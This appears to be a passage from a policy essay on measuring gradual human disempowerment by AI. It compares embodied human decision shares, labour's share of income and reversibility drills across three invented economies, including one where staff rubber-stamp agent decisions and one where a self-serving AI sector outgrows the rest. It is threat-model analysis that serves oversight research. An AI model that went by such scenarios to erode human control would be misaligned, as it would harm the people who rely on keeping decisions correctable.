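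Another 2026 paper called *Position*, which proposes taxing AI by the token, compares a future government funded by AI to states that live on oil revenue, since neither depends much on its citizens' work. An office could track this dependence by publishing the share of tax revenue that depends on people's wages. A fall would be a reason to look closer but wouldn't prove that citizens had lost influence. Autor and Kausik (2026) point out in *Resolving the automation paradox* that Norway is a democracy that puts its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. An index like Sahoo's could fill part of the gap for culture.

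The human share also can't show which people have influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that it leaves this question unresolved. Retail's embodied share is 54.7% whether 5,000 managers or five executives make the human decisions. The office could also publish the smallest number of people who together account for half of the human share.

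### Three invented histories

Adding a small AI sector to the example economy can show which changes the embodied share would detect. The sector trains models and builds data centres. It spends 50 cents of each dollar of output on its own services and sells nothing to the other industries. At the start it produces $10 million a year, half of which is new data centres for its own use, which count as final demand because they are an investment. The sector's decisions have 20 cents at stake per dollar of output, and people make 5% of them. Households make the other $130 million of final purchases.

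At the start, people can revise the instructions behind 80% of the AI decisions in shops and carriers, and they notice 90% of planted problems. The economy then develops in one of three ways.

- **Supervised delegation.** Shops and carriers give more decisions to agents, so the direct human share falls from 80% to 30% in retail and from 50% to 20% in logistics. Managers remain as good as before at noticing problems and revising instructions.
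- **Empty approval.** Agents take over the same decisions, but staff have to approve each one. They accept everything, and everyone who understood the instructions leaves.
- **Closed AI sector.** Shops, carriers and software firms don't change. The AI sector grows to $400 million of output and still sells only to itself.

The closed AI sector resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which economic growth hides a loss of human influence. The next table gives the results.

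| Measure | Start | Supervised delegation | Empty approval | Closed AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied human share of retail | 54.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 54.7% |
| The same, counting every approved decision as human | 54.7% | 22.5% | 74.3% | 54.7% |
| The same, with credit for instructions people can revise | 68.8% | 59.8% | 22.5% | 68.8% |
| Human share of all decisions in the economy | 45.4% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
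| Share of all decision weight that lies behind household purchases | 92% | 92% | 92% | 23% |

The embodied share of retail can't distinguish supervised delegation from empty approval. Counting approvals makes this worse, because an economy where staff accept everything then appears to have gained human judgment. Giving credit for revisable instructions clearly separates the two cases. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the tests inside firms, and the supply-chain calculation only carries their results through to the final product.

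The calculation misses the closed AI sector. The way a household's groceries are produced hasn't changed, so their human share is still 54.7%, but household purchases have fallen as a share of the economy from 96% to 39%. GDP has risen from $135 million to $330 million, which most governments would welcome. An office that published a headline figure only for household purchases would report no change.

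The human share of all decisions falls under gradual disempowerment, but it also falls under supervised delegation. The clearest sign of disempowerment is that the human share of decision weight behind household purchases drops from 92% to 23%.

This figure could also give false alarms. During a railway boom, for example, a growing part of the economy would be building track and locomotives, so the share supplying household purchases would temporarily fall. The statistician could check for this by assigning the use of new equipment to the products it helps to make, as carbon accountants do. If new data centres went on to serve shops and hospitals, the household share would recover, but if after ten years they were still used mainly to build more data centres, the fall would be much harder to dismiss.

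### Labour's share of income and AI's share of GDP

Governments could already watch other figures. The best known is labour's share of income, which in the United States fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It measures labour compensation as a percentage of the value added by businesses outside farming, in a series that begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). It stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). A different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers are likely to receive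 less than half of the country's income for 2026 as a whole, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929.

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken calls a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" of AI agents. His argument depends on how readily firms replace workers with agents. If the price of an agent halves and firms use twice as many, they spend the same amount on agents. But if agents can do a worker's job almost perfectly, firms might use three times as many after the same price cut and spend 50% more, so a larger share of income goes to the agents' owners.

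Yet Prakken argues that the official figure is misleading because it includes taxes on production and imports, such as customs duties, in total income. Suppose businesses pay $55 billion in wages and $5 billion in these taxes, and keep $40 billion in profit. Labour's share of the $100 billion total is 55%. If customs duties rise by $4 billion the next year and businesses pass the cost on to customers, labour's share falls to 52.9%, although wages and profits are the same. Without the taxes, it is 57.9% in both years. With this correction, Prakken finds no decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, but his data stop just before the record low.

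Even a genuine fall is ambiguous. Autor and Kausik list five leading explanations for the long decline: technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. They also show that the decline can raise wages. In their notation, the wage is

w = λ(Y/L)

where λ is labour's share and Y/L is output per hour of work. Suppose automation lowers λ from 60% to 57% but raises output per hour from $50 to $55. The average wage then rises from $30 to $31.35. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes a competitive economy, and they expect wages to fall if companies reduce labour's share by using market power. They also warn that a falling share can increase inequality and create political risks even when average wages rise.

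Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters, although the labour share was at a record low. A minister who relied on the labour share alone could not tell whether AI had helped lower it.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's share of US GDP was under 1% in 2025. The table shows what both figures would be in the three histories. It uses the wages from the earlier labour example and assumes that the AI sector pays 5 cents in wages per dollar of output. Shops and carriers cut their payrolls by a quarter under supervised delegation but keep everyone under empty approval. The agents they use cost too little to affect the figures.

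| Signal | Start | Supervised delegation | Empty approval | Closed AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 69% | 56% | 69% | 34% |
| AI sector's share of GDP | 4% | 4% | 4% | 61% |

Both figures show the closed AI sector, which the embodied share of retail misses. But labour's share falls in the economy where managers keep control and stays level in the one where they lose it, so anyone who relied on it would worry about the wrong one. The one great advantage of the official labour figures is that they appear every quarter, while an account of decisions would be years late.

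### Whether people could take the decisions back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that permanent disempowerment requires that humans lose influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. The human share measures only the loss of influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require an organisation to have kept its expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating.

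A supermarket chain could test the indicator with a drill: turn off the ordering agent in ten randomly chosen stores for a week, have staff place the orders, and record how many are on time and how much food is wasted. Suppose staff place 80% of the orders on time in the first year and 45% three years later, while the human share of orders in normal weeks stays the same. Staff would have become much less able to take over, and the human share would not have shown it.

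Drills also give staff practice. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), which is on Collins's list, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators who handle only the exceptions get fewer chances to prepare for them. Stores that run drills every year would therefore do better than stores that never do, so to get a typical result, the supermarket should each time test stores it hasn't drilled before.

A successful drill in ten stores doesn't show that every supermarket in the country could return to human buyers at once. Ten stores can borrow experienced buyers from the rest of the chain, but in a national switch, supermarkets would compete for the same few people. Competition could also stop a capable firm from taking decisions back. If human buyers would raise a supermarket's costs by 20%, it might keep the agent however well its staff did in the drill, so the drill should record the extra cost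 as well as the quality of the decisions. Even if a drill shows that skills have been lost, *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* doubts that this would necessarily lead to total disempowerment.

Whether the human share would fall early enough to act on depends on how quickly people lose these abilities. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its model that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, and also tries rates from 3% to 15%. It bases these rates on research into outsourcing and skill loss, not on measurements of AI's effects. Institutions would lose half their capacity in about eight years at the 8% rate and in just over four years at 15%.

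Suppose the office publishes its figures three years late, and the government needs another four years to pass a law and put it into effect.

| Capacity lost per year | Lost when the figures appear | Lost when the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 19% |
| 8% | 22% | 44% |
| 15% | 39% | 68% |

The warning would still be useful at the slower rates, but at 15% a year most of the capacity would be gone before the law took effect. If firms automate whole chains of tasks at once, as Demirer and colleagues expect, the share could also stay level for years and then drop, giving no early warning. For industries where a failure would be most dangerous, the office should collect monthly override counts and run yearly drills instead of waiting for the full account.

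### Checking against past automation

Researchers could test the indicator on industries that automated long ago. In consumer lending, for example, banks came to rely on credit scores for many decisions that loan officers used to make. Banks made this change at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. The following check is an illustration, and no such study appears to exist.

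For each bank and year, the researchers would first estimate the human share from old lending manuals, staff records and files showing when officers overruled the score. They would then measure influence using none of the same figures, such as by looking at how often a branch manager obtained an exception for a local business, how often a refused applicant got a decision changed, and how long the bank took to change a scoring rule after complaints. The human share would have given a useful warning only if it usually fell a few years before these measures did, rather than at the same time or later.

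The researchers would have to decide whose influence to track. Loan officers clearly lost discretion, but some applicants may have gained if officers had been treating people like them unfairly. If the researchers tracked only officers, they would find disempowerment almost by definition.

Researchers would also need cases in which the share of decisions made by humans fell without people losing anything important, because a study of losses alone can't show how often the indicator gives false alarms. Sweden's parental benefit might be one such case. Machines now make most of the decisions about it, but parliament still makes the law they apply.

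In the follow-up post to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, co-author Douglas suggests studying other parallels, including Meiji Japan, company rule in India, the decline of the British aristocracy and powerful recommendation algorithms. The aristocracy would be a demanding test. A landowner in 1850 may have made as many of the decisions on his estate as his grandfather had, so an account of the estate would show no change. But the economy outside it had grown, much as the closed AI sector outgrows the shops. An account would have detected the decline only if it measured landowners' share of all the country's decisions.

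Recommendation algorithms are closer to current AI, and platforms may still have detailed records. Researchers could ask whether editors and users lost the ability to change what spread only after software began choosing most of what people saw.

A handful of past cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the human share fell first in eight out of ten past losses of influence, the 95% confidence interval for the indicator's true success rate would be about 44% to 97%. These cases also all moved influence from some people to others. There is no historical example of people as a whole losing influence to machines, so a good record would be encouraging but couldn't settle whether the indicator would work for AI.

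### What a government could do at each threshold

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring which interventions work. Nobody appears to have found such a threshold for an economy. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, and set each level according to what legitimacy and reversibility require in that area. A single national minimum, such as 50%, would apply the same standard to a power grid and a chain of clothes shops.

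A government can choose when to act by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. If an unnecessary response would cost c and failing to respond to a real loss would cost m, it should act when the chance of a real loss is above

c/(c + m)

This assumes that the response would work. Suppose failing to act against gradual disempowerment would cost $50 billion more than acting. A $2 billion programme of drills is then worthwhile if the chance of disempowerment is above 4%. A $100 billion programme to bring back human decision-makers across several industries is worthwhile only above 67%. In the example at the start of this section, a sharp fall in the human share meant a 40% chance, which would justify the drills but not the larger programme. If staff also did badly on the planted errors, the chance was 84%, which would justify both.

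But people who think disempowerment would be permanent will put a much higher cost on missing it. If that cost is $500 billion, the cut-off for the larger programme drops from 67% to 17%, and the fall in the human share alone would justify the programme. Two ministers could therefore accept the same statistics and disagree about what to do.

The table gives illustrative thresholds, which a government should revise as it learns how often each warning is right.

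| Warning | Possible trigger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The embodied human share falls by 5 points in two years under more than one set of weights, or the share of decisions behind household purchases falls by 10 | Find the industries responsible, plant errors there and run drills |
| Serious | The fall continues, and staff in an important industry fail half of their drills | Require firms to keep enough trained staff, give customers a right to change their suppliers' agents' instructions, and pause further delegation of high-stakes decisions |
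| Critical | People could take back less than a quarter of the decisions in electricity, food or payments | Return some decisions to people, train replacements and ban supply chains in those industries that have no human decision |

Responding to a critical warning might no longer be possible, because the responses depend on the experts whose disappearance triggered it. Spending money on training and drills early is therefore safer, even though some of that spending will prove unnecessary. RAND's researchers are working on "agency audits" that could come even earlier, by assessing how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

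A government could also learn whether its responses work by introducing them gradually. For example, it could require drills at half of the country's electricity companies, chosen at random, and at the rest two years later. If by then staff at the first half were no better at taking over than staff at the rest, the government could try something else before extending the rule to food and payments.
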